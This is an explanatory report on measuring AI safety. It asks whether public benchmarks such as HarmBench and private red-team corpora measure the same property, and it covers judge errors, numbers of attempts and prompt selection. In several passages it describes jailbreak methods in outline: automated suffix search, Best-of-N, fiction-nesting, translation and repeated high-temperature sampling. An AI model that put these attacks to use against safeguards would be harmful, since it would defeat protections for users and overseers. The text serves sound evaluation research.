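# Whether public safety benchmarks and private red-team tests measure the same property, and how to validate a safety benchmark

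## The two kinds of test, and what "the same construct" means

Developers, governments and outside researchers test AI language models for safety in two main ways. One is the *public safety benchmark*, a published set of prompts with a fixed scoring rule, which anyone can run to compare models. The other is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model, trying to get it to do something it should refuse. Testers who work for a developer, a testing firm or a government body often keep their attacks private, and the collection of these attacks is a *private red-team corpus*. Both kinds of test produce a score that people call "safety".

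It is easy to use a public benchmark in place of a private red-team test, or the reverse. A buyer may read a good benchmark score as a sign that the model would also hold up against a skilled attacker. A developer may offer a clean result from a private test to someone who wanted a comparable public score. Either substitution is sound only if the two tests measure the same property, in some sense of "same". Nobody appears to have published a study that ran a private corpus and public benchmarks on the same frozen models and correlated the results, so the evidence is indirect.

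### A public benchmark: HarmBench

HarmBench is a good example because Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) documented nearly every step of building it. They began with the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, and had GPT-4 condense them into one summary. Using that summary as a guide, they wrote 510 harmful "behaviours" by hand, 400 in text alone and 110 with an image. The behaviours cover seven subjects, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and misinformation.

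They then removed or rewrote requests that many people would have good reasons to make. A student might ask how to insert custom DNA into a virus, for example, so a model that answers has not clearly failed. They also wanted a good share of requests where a model would help more than a search engine does. One of them tried Google on 20 sampled behaviours from each of several datasets, and found answers for half of those from AdvBench, an older dataset, and for none of those from HarmBench's "contextual" behaviours, which attach a request to a specific background text. Finally, they set aside 100 behaviours for development and kept 410 for the test, which nobody may use to tune an attack or a defence.

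Running the benchmark takes three steps. First, an attack method turns each behaviour into test prompts. The simplest method makes the request directly, while others wrap it in a known trick or search automatically for wording that gets past the refusal. Then the target model answers. Finally, a *judge*, which can be a person, a rule or a model, decides whether the answer counts as harmful. For most behaviours, HarmBench's judge is a language model that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned for the task. The result is an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that the judge counts as having produced the unwanted behaviour.

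The meaning of a score depends a good deal on whether harmful code has to work for the attack to count as a success. Mazeika and colleagues count an attack as successful even if the model writes a keylogger full of bugs, because they wanted to separate a model's safeguards from its skill, so that an incompetent model would not look safe. A private tester who cares about real damage could reasonably count only code that runs.

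*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench's main purpose as measuring how robustly a model refuses harmful requests under adversarial pressure. That is its *construct*, the property its makers want the test to measure. But a model's score also depends on the attack used. Across 18 attack methods and 33 models, Mazeika and colleagues found that every attack did poorly against at least one model and every model did poorly against at least one attack. A model therefore has no single HarmBench score unless the attacks are specified.

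Tests with the same name can also use different judges. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard hosted at Stanford, uses HarmBench's 400 text behaviours but scores the answers differently. According to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026), two language models grade each answer on a five-point scale and the leaderboard averages the grades. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. By that definition, the leaderboard's version of HarmBench and the original are different benchmarks.

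### A private corpus, and how it grows

The owners of private corpora publish much less about them, so this description is general. Before releasing a model, a developer asks people, including specialists in fields such as malware or biology, to attack it, and records what they tried and what worked. Mazeika and colleagues describe this manual work as a way for companies to find and fix weaknesses before deployment. They also complain that it scales badly, since no team can cover everything that users will try.

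The collection can then grow as testers add attacks discovered after release, variants of old attacks, and attacks on the latest product's new capabilities. After patching a weakness, engineers can rerun the old attack on the next version to check whether the patch still works. They may also train the model on the records.

Many of the attacks in a corpus with this history are there because they worked on some earlier model, so the corpus is closer to a list of past weaknesses than to a cross-section of what people ask. It also keeps changing, so a 5% success rate in spring and the same rate in autumn may come from two different tests.

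"Private" describes who can see a test's prompts, which can change. One of the five datasets in HELM Safety is a set of red-team attacks that Anthropic released in 2022. Stewart and colleagues found mean pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94 for that set and two others on the leaderboard, with almost every model passing almost every item. This is *saturation*, meaning the test no longer separates the models. The attacks may have become outdated, or developers may have trained on them once they were public, but we can't tell which from the pass rate alone.

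To compare a benchmark with a corpus, a tester therefore has to state what each number estimates. The *estimand* is that exact quantity, which the tester defines before running any prompt. It might be the share of malware requests for which a given judge counts a given model's response as harmful, where paid experts write the requests in English and have up to ten turns of conversation. Two parts of that definition are especially easy to omit. The *prompt distribution* is the mix of requests, by topic, form, language and source, from which the test prompts come. The *model version* is the exact system under test: the model snapshot, its settings, its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), its tools and the safeguards around it. A filter that blocks dangerous questions before they reach the model is part of the version, so removing it changes the system being tested.

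### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how consistently a test gives the same result when repeated. *Construct validity* is how well the evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the intended construct.

A test can be very reliable and correlate with reading ability without measuring it. Suppose a primary school tests reading by measuring the children's feet. Tomorrow's measurements will match today's, and they will correlate with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. But among children of the same age the correlation would almost disappear, and teaching a child to read doesn't make their feet bigger.

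With fixed settings and a fixed judge, a safety benchmark may return nearly the same score every time. It may also rank newer models above older ones, as everyone expected. The score could still track something other than safety that improves with each generation of models, such as general ability.

Poor reliability causes the opposite mistake, because noise can make two tests of the same construct look like tests of different things. If two tests measure exactly the same construct, each with a reliability of 0.7, the standard theory of test scores puts the correlation between them at 0.7. Testing more models will not bring it to 1.

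### What it takes for a test to be valid

Psychologists have argued about validity for seventy years, and their disagreements matter here because they lead to different verdicts on the same data.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) brought the term "construct validity" into wide use. It addressed traits such as anxiety, which have no agreed measure. Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". A construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a web of laws that tie it to other constructs and to things that can be observed. Validating a test means deriving predictions from this network and checking them. If a test correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense a person is, and hardly at all with social class or career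 plans, the pattern supports the interpretation that it measures anxiety rather than, for example, academic ambition.

On this account, validity comes in degrees and depends on agreement about the construct. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one researcher who takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second researcher that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. "Safety" is ambiguous in the same way. One person may use it to mean refusing plainly harmful requests and another to mean resisting a week of expert attack, so they can draw different conclusions from the same result and both be right.

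Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this into a procedure. They argued that every test combines a trait with a method, and that the method itself affects the scores. They therefore proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and examining all the correlations together. Measures of one trait by different methods should agree (*convergent evidence*). They should also agree more closely than measures of different traits do, even when those different traits share a method (*discriminant evidence*). Real data often fail to meet these conditions. The method mattered far more than the trait in figures from 1934 that Campbell and Fiske reprint, where classmates' ratings of courtesy and of honesty correlated at 0.74, while classmates' ratings of courtesy and a word-association test of courtesy correlated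 at 0.13.

Two public benchmarks might agree because they use the same judge. A public benchmark and a private corpus usually have less in common, so agreement between them would be stronger evidence that they measure the same construct. Discriminant evidence needs a second construct, and an obvious candidate is *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful prompts. If models with higher safety scores also over-refuse more, the safety test may be measuring a general reluctance to answer.

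Samuel Messick's handbook chapter "Validity" (1989) combined these kinds of evidence into a single judgement about how well evidence and theory support the inferences people draw from a score and the actions they base on it. He described two basic faults in tests. A test may leave out part of its construct, as when a benchmark of single English prompts is used to measure safety in long conversations. Its scores may also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, as when a judge marks long answers as harmful because they are long.

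*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that all this had become too elaborate. It defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test scores. Correlations with other tests are not part of the definition. The foot test fails because reading ability has no effect on feet, even though the test's scores correlate with reading ability in the school.

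Michael Kane's "Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores" (2013) starts with the intended use of the score. The evaluator writes out each inference from the observed answers to a score, from the score to performance on all prompts of that sort, from there to behaviour outside the test, and finally to a decision, then looks for the weakest one. Stewart and colleagues analyse HELM's HarmBench score similarly. The data are passes and failures on single items, the claim is that a higher-scoring model refuses harmful requests more consistently, and the warrant linking them is that one construct drives the answers.

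The accounts disagree if "safety" is not a single attribute. Borsboom and colleagues' view implies that no test, public or private, could then be valid for safety, though a test might still be valid for something narrower. On Kane's view, a mixed score could still support a modest use, such as deciding which of two models to examine further. Campbell and Fiske quote an older position from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who held that two sets of operations give two concepts and strictly deserve two names. By that rule, a benchmark and a red-team exercise measure different properties by definition, so there is no point in investigating whether they measure the same one. But then neither result would support conclusions about behaviour outside its own procedure, and people run safety tests to draw such conclusions.

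### One cause, or a sum of parts

The idea that a construct causes the answers fits some scores much better than others. The APGAR score for newborns, for example, is the sum of the 0, 1 or 2 points that a doctor or midwife gives for each of heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. It is a *composite*, meaning that the five observations make up the score and no hidden "APGAR" quantity causes them.

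If a single construct causes the results on every item, those results have to correlate across models that differ in that construct. For example, if one tendency to refuse drives the answers to every prompt, a model with more of it should do better on all of them, apart from noise and differences in difficulty. Researchers can test this with *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that explain passes and failures by each AI model's position on one or more hidden dimensions and by the difficulty of each item.

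The parts of a composite need not correlate. The five newborn signs often worsen together because a lack of oxygen affects all of them, but the score would be useful even if they did not, since a midwife wants to know about a slow heart whatever the colour of the skin. If the five signs always changed together, four would be redundant. Similarly, a developer might train a model carefully on weapons questions and neglect harassment, and a summary of the model's safety should reflect both. Low correlation between the parts would then result from how developers train models, not from a defect in the score. Cronbach and Meehl made a related point when they warned that high internal consistency can lower validity, since whether items should correlate depends on the theory of the construct.

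Composites are common in AI testing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 61.2% of the definitions treated the target as a composite and 36.5% as a single whole. It recommends measuring the parts of a composite separately. HarmBench also looks like a composite, since Stewart and colleagues found that one dimension could not account for its item scores on HELM Safety. Such a score can still rank models on overall safety, as they acknowledge, but two models with equal totals may have different weaknesses.

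Correlations between composite scores are also hard to interpret, because they can be modest when both tests measure perfectly and very high when half the content differs. Suppose a benchmark averages four kinds of harm and a private corpus averages four kinds, with only two in common. Suppose also that each test measures its four kinds perfectly, and that scores on every kind have the same variance across models, set here to 1. If the kinds of harm are uncorrelated, the two totals correlate at 2/4, or 0.5. If every pair of different harms instead correlates at 0.5, the covariance of the two sums is 2 + 14 × 0.5 = 9 and the variance of each is 4 + 12 × 0.5 = 10, so the totals correlate at 0.9, even though the tests still share only two kinds of harm.

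### Three meanings of "the same"

Whether the two tests measure the same thing can be a question about rank, level or the underlying property, and the answers can differ.

A buyer choosing between models cares about rank, that is, whether the models that do best on the benchmark also do best against the private attacks. Desai and colleagues ask a similar question about public benchmarks, comparing how they rank models and not the size of the scores. They point out that when two benchmarks that claim to measure the same concept rank models differently, one or both may be invalid, or their makers may have defined the concept in different but legitimate ways.

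The level of the attack success rate matters to someone deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Imagine three models with attack success rates of 1%, 2% and 3% on a benchmark and 10%, 20% and 30% on a private corpus. The rankings are identical, but a rule that permits release below 5% would pass all three models on the benchmark and none on the private corpus. Neither rate measures the risk in actual use, which also depends on how often people try such attacks and what harm a successful one causes.

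The underlying property matters to anyone who wants to predict behaviour that neither test covered. Two tests can produce the same ranking without measuring the same property, as the foot test shows. Tests that do measure the same property may still give different scores because one is harder, and they can use different procedures. Cronbach and Meehl note that physicists speak of the temperature of both the sun and a gas in a room, though no single instrument measures both, because theory connects the two procedures to one quantity.

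Safety testing has no theory that strong, but it allows experiments. If both scores depend on one property, changing that property should change both. Mazeika and colleagues report a small result of this kind. They trained an open model to refuse under one automated attack, which searches for strings of characters that make compliance likely. The model became more robust against every attack they tried, though it gained less against some attacks that worked differently, such as those in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. Part of the change seems to have been general and part specific to the attack used in training.

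Cronbach and Meehl borrowed a distinction about coaching: a rise in a pupil's test score is evidence for the test's validity if coaching also improves the pupil's schoolwork, and evidence against it if only the score improves. A developer who trains on prompts like those in a public benchmark is coaching the model, and so is one who patches every attack in its own private corpus. In both cases, it would help to know whether the model's results on the other test also changed.

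## When two attack success rates can be compared

If attacks succeed 40% of the time against one model and 65% of the time against another, that alone does not show that the first model is safer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, illustrate the problem with a medical trial in which 40% of patients on the standard treatment are alive after three years, compared with 65% of those on a new treatment. A larger share of the second group survived, but a doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better for future patients assumes that they resemble the patients in the trial and that survival is the right thing to count. The two figures must also measure the same thing. If the researchers had followed the new group for only two years, the comparison would be invalid however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that people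 who compare attack success rates often make this kind of mistake.

### From a general worry to a percentage

Their framework has four levels. The first is a broad concept, such as safety, and a general aim, such as finding out whether a bank's chatbot will help people commit fraud.

The second is a *probabilistic threat model*, which makes the aim exact by specifying the success criteria (which responses count as undesirable), the distribution of goals (the population of harmful requests that attackers want answered) and the conditions (what attackers can see and change, and what resources they have). For the bank, a response might count as undesirable if a fraud investigator would say it helps someone empty another person's account. The goals might be fraud requests in the proportions investigators see, and the attacker might have an ordinary customer account and ten tries at each goal.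 These choices, together with a rule for combining the ten results, define the estimand, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability.

The third level is the protocol that testers run. A list of 300 prompts might stand in for all fraud requests, and a language model might stand in for the investigator. The fourth level is the rate measured by running the protocol, such as 7%.

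Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together suffice for a meaningful comparison of two rates. *Conceptual coherence* requires that a difference between the two estimands support the conclusion someone wants to draw. *Measurement validity* requires that each measured rate be a good estimate of its own estimand. An exact definition does not guarantee conceptual coherence. A tester could define an undesirable response as one containing the word "hibiscus" and measure the rate of such responses perfectly, but nobody would learn anything about safety.

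Two attack success rates measured with the same procedure may still not be comparable, because the developer may have trained the model on the prompts between the two tests. Different procedures can also measure the same quantity. For example, to measure toxic speech in Canada, a tester needs one definition of it but separate tests in English and French. Similarly, a public benchmark and a private corpus could in principle estimate the same quantity with different prompts.

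*AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova et al., 2024), an earlier workshop paper, argued that attack success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later version allows the comparison when both conditions hold. It also exempts red-teaming that aims only to find examples of failure, since a single working attack proves that the failure is possible, whatever the success rate.

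### How many tries the attacker gets

An attack success rate is often the share of harmful requests that a tester got answered, rather than the share of attempts that worked. The tester tries each request several times and counts it as a success if any try works, so more tries mean a higher rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported attack success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG, an automated search for strings of characters that make a model comply. Huang's method leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. It produced 392 responses to each request, eight from each of 49 settings, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge, whereas GCG got only one response per request.

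If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.01, this is about 39% in 50 tries and 98% in 392. A request that the model refuses 99 times out of 100 would almost certainly count as a success under Huang's method and a failure under GCG's.

To find out how much the settings themselves contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues ran the same 100 harmful requests from MaliciousInstruct on two Llama 2 chat models, drawing 49 responses to each request at every setting. For the larger model, the success rate for a single response stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's word choice is). But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed in any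 one response, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-response average, but the small chances added up over 49 responses.

The number of tries can therefore reverse a ranking even if both systems get the same number of tries. If system C complies with every harmful request 1% of the time, and system D always complies with 2% of the requests and never with the rest, the attack success rate on a single try is 1% for C and 2% for D. After 50 tries at each request, it is about 39% for C and still 2% for D. Which system is safer depends on whether attackers can keep trying. A company that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests might reasonably care about the rate after three tries, while a company that publishes its model for anyone to download should probably care about the rate after thousands.

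C and D also show why a tester can't convert an average single-try rate into a 50-try rate with the formula: the result depends on how the chances vary between requests. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) starts from earlier findings that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of tries, for jailbreaks as well as for mathematical problems. But *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that a clean power law holds for Best-of-N, an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a prompt. A tester who needs the rate at 1,000 tries would do better to measure it than to extrapolate from fewer tries.

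The number of attempts also affects how attacks rank. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request with DeepInception, which hides the request inside layers of fiction. On the open model Vicuna, rewriting succeeded for 64% of 50 requests and DeepInception for 32%. But rewriting had five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception had one response. When rewriting had one search and DeepInception had five responses, rewriting succeeded for 16% and DeepInception for 66%. The exact gap means little, because the change also affected how rewriting searches, and Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the runs. Still, a reversal this large is a good reason to distrust any ranking of attacks that had unequal numbers of attempts.

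It is unclear how much elaborate attacks add to simply sending the same prompt repeatedly. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one, unaltered, to a Llama 2 chat model 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as harmful. The best method in the original study had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%.

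That 83% is probably too high. Very high temperatures produce a lot of garbled text, and 50 responses give a judge 50 chances to mistake it for help. Nguyen and colleagues used the same classifier to judge a similar test, with 100 responses to each of 50 unaltered requests at an ordinary temperature. The classifier counted 80% of the requests as successes, but a language model with written scoring criteria counted 50%, and an informal check by hand found about 42%. Still, the same Llama 2 model had refused all 50 requests when Nguyen and colleagues asked only once, so even 42% is a large effect of asking repeatedly.

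Readers often can't tell which calculation a paper used. Chouldechova and colleagues found that Chu's group used "Top-1" for the share of goals that at least one variant of an attack achieves, while another group used it for the best variant's success rate across all goals. If two variants each work on a different half of the goals, the first calculation gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

### Which prompts are in the test

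Suppose testers attack two systems with direct requests and with long scenarios that hide a request in a story. System A fails on 2% of the direct requests and 30% of the scenarios. System B fails on 8% and 15%. If the test is 90% direct requests and 10% scenarios, A's attack success rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%, and B's is 8.7%. If the test is 20% direct requests and 80% scenarios, A's rate is 24.4% and B's is 13.6%.

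The ranking reverses even without noise or error, and more prompts of the same kinds would only confirm both results. If w is the share of scenarios, A's attack success rate is 2 + 28w percent and B's is 8 + 7w percent. The rates are equal at w = 6/21, or about 29%, where both are 10%. A public benchmark made mostly of short requests could easily fall below that share of scenarios, and a corpus of expert attacks above it.

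Judging which system is safer overall requires deciding how much each kind of prompt matters. Someone who expects mainly casual misuse might choose A, and someone who expects determined attackers might choose B.

When two systems are tested on different mixes of prompts, one can look safer even though it fails more often on every kind of prompt. Suppose A fails on 2% of direct requests and 15% of scenarios, and B fails on 8% and 30%. If a private tester runs A on the scenario-heavy mix, its rate is 12.4%. If B's developer quotes a rate from the mix of mostly direct requests, it is 10.2%, so B looks safer. This can happen when a buyer compares one company's private result with another's public score.

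Comparisons between types of harm have similar problems. If a model has a higher attack success rate on requests about adult content than on requests about crime, it isn't necessarily more vulnerable to the first category. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the two sets of prompts, so one may be much harder than the other. They make one exception, when each set is a fair sample of the harmful requests that real users send, because the difference then shows which type of harm the model assists more often in practice.

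Some prompts should not be in the test. Chouldechova and colleagues found "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" among the 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had labelled as harmful. They also examined the ten prompts on political activities, for which Chu's group had reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's rules. Complying would clearly break those rules for only one of the ten prompts and clearly would not for two. The other seven were borderline, often because they asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden without giving it enough detail to do it. A high success rate on such prompts may just mean that the model is answering reasonable questions.

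### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some harmful responses, and it flags some harmless ones. Call the share of harmful responses that it catches TPR, for true positive rate, and the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags FPR, for false positive rate. If α is the true attack success probability for a single try, the expected measured rate is

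TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose system A truly fails 2% of the time and B fails 4% of the time. The judge catches 90% of the harmful responses from both. But A often explains at length why a request is dangerous, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of its harmless responses, compared with 1% of B's. A's measured rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7%, while B's is 0.9 × 4% + 0.01 × 96% = 4.6%. A looks worse, although it fails half as often. False positives distort the measured rate most when real failures are rare, because nearly all the responses are then harmless and could be wrongly flagged.

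Two systems with the same true failure rate can get different measured attack success rates, even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems fail half the time and the judge correctly labels 80% of each system's responses. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

Some evidence suggests that real judges behave this way. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), whose rule-based judge gave their attack a 24% success rate on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, which reverses the order. Mazeika and colleagues found that attack success rates on HarmBench fall when models write longer answers. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that this is because the judge's errors vary with length,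 since extra text at the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested this more directly, using 6,642 human-labelled responses from five attacks on four open models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the HarmBench judge's accuracy ranged from 45%, on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests, to 58%, on Gemma-27B's. The judges' mistakes also distorted the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers adjusted for false positives and the lowest afterward.

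Those accuracy figures come from labellers who saw only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample leaves out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The adjustment removes false alarms but does not restore harmful responses that the first judge missed. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judges on two other sets with human labels and found that the HarmBench judge consistently agreed strongly with those labels. The difference in samples probably explains part of the disagreement between the two studies. Both support the conclusion that a judge's accuracy on one collection of responses is weak evidence about its accuracy on another.

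Repeated tries increase false alarms as well as real successes. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, will count about 39.5% of goals as successes after 50 tries at each, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. A perfect judge would report the same rate for a model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time. A tester who has checked the judge only on single responses can't tell these two cases apart.

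Researchers can correct for a judge's mistakes if they label enough responses by hand. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) tested this on general answer quality rather than safety, treating human votes from Chatbot Arena as the correct answers. Uncorrected scores from a model judge were biased and could rank the models in the wrong order. Estimating the judge's error rates from a small labelled sample and correcting for them removed most of the bias. For safety tests, the labelled sample would have to include responses from every system being compared, because the judge's error rate on one system may not apply to another.

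### Prompts that are there because they worked

Many private corpora grow by keeping successful attacks, which can bias comparisons against or in favor of the model used to collect them. For example, models X and Y might each fail on 10% of a large pool of prompts. X's developer tests X on the pool and saves every prompt that succeeds. If a third of those prompts also succeed against Y, the attack success rate on the corpus is 100% for X and 33% for Y, even though the models are equally vulnerable to the full pool. The developer then trains X until it refuses every saved prompt. X's rate falls to 0% while Y's stays at 33%, but X may be barely better than before on fresh prompts from the same pool.

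Chance can also distort the comparison. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a 5% chance of breaking a model on any one try. A single pass will produce about 50 successes, which the testers save. If they run those 50 again on the same model, only two or three will work. If engineers had patched the model between the two runs, they might wrongly credit the patch with a fall from 100% to 5%. To avoid this, they need to run the saved prompts several times on the old model before they measure the new one.

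The best experimental evidence on selection comes from ordinary language tasks. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took four public datasets of questions about English text and used an algorithm to remove the questions that were easy for a chosen "adversary" model. They did this separately with each of 18 adversaries. The remaining questions were harder for nearly all the models. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest adversaries. The models' ranking also depended on which adversary was used, and scores fell most for models built from the same base as the adversary.

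Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same unfairness in two datasets whose questions people had written to fool a model, which is closer to what red-teamers do. However, they had few such datasets, and none tested safety. They also found that filtering kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed. If this happens in safety testing, a corpus of successful attacks will contain disproportionately many borderline requests, where people disagree about whether the model failed.

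*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in several languages, used models from five companies to choose its questions, which might penalise later models from those companies. To check for this, *M-GATE* rescored every model on five versions of the test, each with one company's influence on the selection removed. Each version is easier for every model, so the paper compared how much that company's own models gained with how much the others did. A red team with a private corpus could run the same check if it had recorded which model each attack first broke.

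Rerunning old successes still tells engineers whether their patches work, but it gives no fair basis for comparing their model with a competitor's.

### When a ranking survives

Most people may only want to know which system is safer, and errors that affect every system alike sometimes leave the order unchanged. The examples above show when this happens.

If system A fails less often than B on every kind of prompt, A will have the lower rate under any mix of prompts, as long as both systems face the same mix. If A is less likely than B to comply with each request on any one try, A will also have the lower rate for any number of independent tries. If the judge has the same error rates on both systems and flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones, the expected measured rates will rank the systems correctly. This follows from the earlier formula, since the measured rate is FPR +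 (TPR − FPR) × α, which rises with α. Prompt selection won't distort the ranking if the testers chose the prompts without regard to how either system, or a close relative of either, responded to them.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a ranking can be right even when they fail, especially if the measured rates are far apart. Suppose a tester knows only that the judge catches between 80% and 100% of harmful responses and wrongly flags between 0% and 5% of harmless ones, with possibly different values for each system. Measured single-try rates of 60% and 20% then establish the order, since the first system's true rate is at least 58% and the second's is at most 25%. Measured rates of 6% and 4% don't, because the first system's true rate could be 1% and the second's 5%.

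Nguyen and colleagues provide an encouraging case. They ran eight attacks on three open models and used three judges: a search for refusal phrases, the fine-tuned classifier, and the language model with written scoring criteria. The ranking of the attacks changed drastically. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic came first under the phrase search, with a 96% success rate, and last under the language model, with 2.7%. Many of the "successes" on Vicuna were just translations of the request back into English. But the ranking of the models did not change. Averaged over the eight attacks, their published results give these rates:

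| Model | Phrase search | Fine-tuned classifier | Language model with criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 87% | 28% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Llama 2-7B | 45% | 15% | 10% |

Vicuna is weakly protected and Llama 2 is cautious, so most reasonable tests should distinguish them. The best current models may differ much less, and Andriushchenko's results for two versions of Claude show that changing the judge can reverse a ranking. Three small models are also too few to establish a general rule.

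Even when the ranking is stable, the percentages depend on the judge. Vicuna's rate is roughly twice Llama 2's when the phrase search is the judge, and nearly five times as high when the language model is. Anyone who sets a limit on the measured rate must therefore adjust it to the judge. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this by putting the highest acceptable true failure rate into the formula. If that rate is 5%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, the limit on the measured rate is 10% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%. For a second judge that also catches 90% of harmful responses but wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones, the limit is about 5.5%. A measured rate of 8% would be acceptable with the first judge but too high with the second.

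## How much a clean result shows

A clean result, with no harmful responses, is the best a model can get on a safety test, but it is weak evidence of safety if an unsafe model would probably have got the same result. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change a tester's mind. She describes the mathematics as elementary and traces the central bound to a 1983 medical article. The paper is a single-author preprint, and nobody appears to have published a reply to it. Anyone can check the arithmetic, so the lack of review matters more for the assumptions.

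### The evidential ceiling

Suppose a tester is deciding between two hypotheses, that a model gives harmful responses to 1% of prompts of some kind, which the tester considers too risky, or to 0.5%, which is acceptable. Kaur sets the safer rate at half the riskier one because a 50% reduction is the improvement safety reports most often claim.

A test result multiplies the odds of the riskier hypothesis by a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of that result from the riskier model divided by its probability from the safer one. Kaur's *evidential ceiling* is the largest factor by which any single result could shift those odds, given a limited testing budget. With a fixed list of prompts, a clean result, with no failures, is the strongest possible evidence for safety, so its likelihood ratio determines the ceiling for such evidence.

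A model that gives a harmful response with probability p avoids doing so on one prompt with probability 1 − p, and on n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)^n. If p_u is the riskier model's harm rate and p_s the safer model's, the likelihood ratio of a clean sheet is

[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n.

AdvBench has 520 prompts. If one model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and another to 0.5%, the riskier model would get a clean result 0.54% of the time and the safer one 7.4% of the time. A tester who thought a model was equally likely to be either one should, after a clean result, put the chance that it is the riskier one at about 7%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the models would get clean results 59% and 77% of the time, so a clean result should lower the same tester's estimate from 50% to only about 44%.

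Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where one bit halves or doubles the odds. The clean result provides 3.78 bits in the first case and 0.38 in the second. These values depend on which safer rate is used for comparison. If a 0.1% harm rate were compared with a rate of zero, the ratio would be 0.59 instead of 0.77, but 520 prompts would still be too few to provide much evidence.

Kaur also says that a clean sheet can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. At the 1% rate, a clean sheet provides 3.78 bits of evidence and one harmful response in 520 provides 2.77. Both results favour the safer hypothesis, because the riskier model would give about five harmful responses on average and the safer one between two and three. At the 0.1% rate, however, one harmful response favours the riskier hypothesis by about 1.5 to 1. A clean sheet cannot prove that a model is incapable of a failure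 at any harm rate.

### How many prompts a clean result needs

Kaur uses *false certification* for the case in which a model with an unacceptable harm rate gets through the whole test without a harmful response. Her main sample sizes are these:

| What the clean result should achieve | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the riskier hypothesis | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
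| Hold false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The number of prompts needed grows about tenfold whenever the harm rate falls tenfold. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't even halve the odds that the model has the riskier rate once that rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur says the rates for chemical and biological weapons requests are contested and mostly unmeasured, and she does not claim that any particular harm is this rare.

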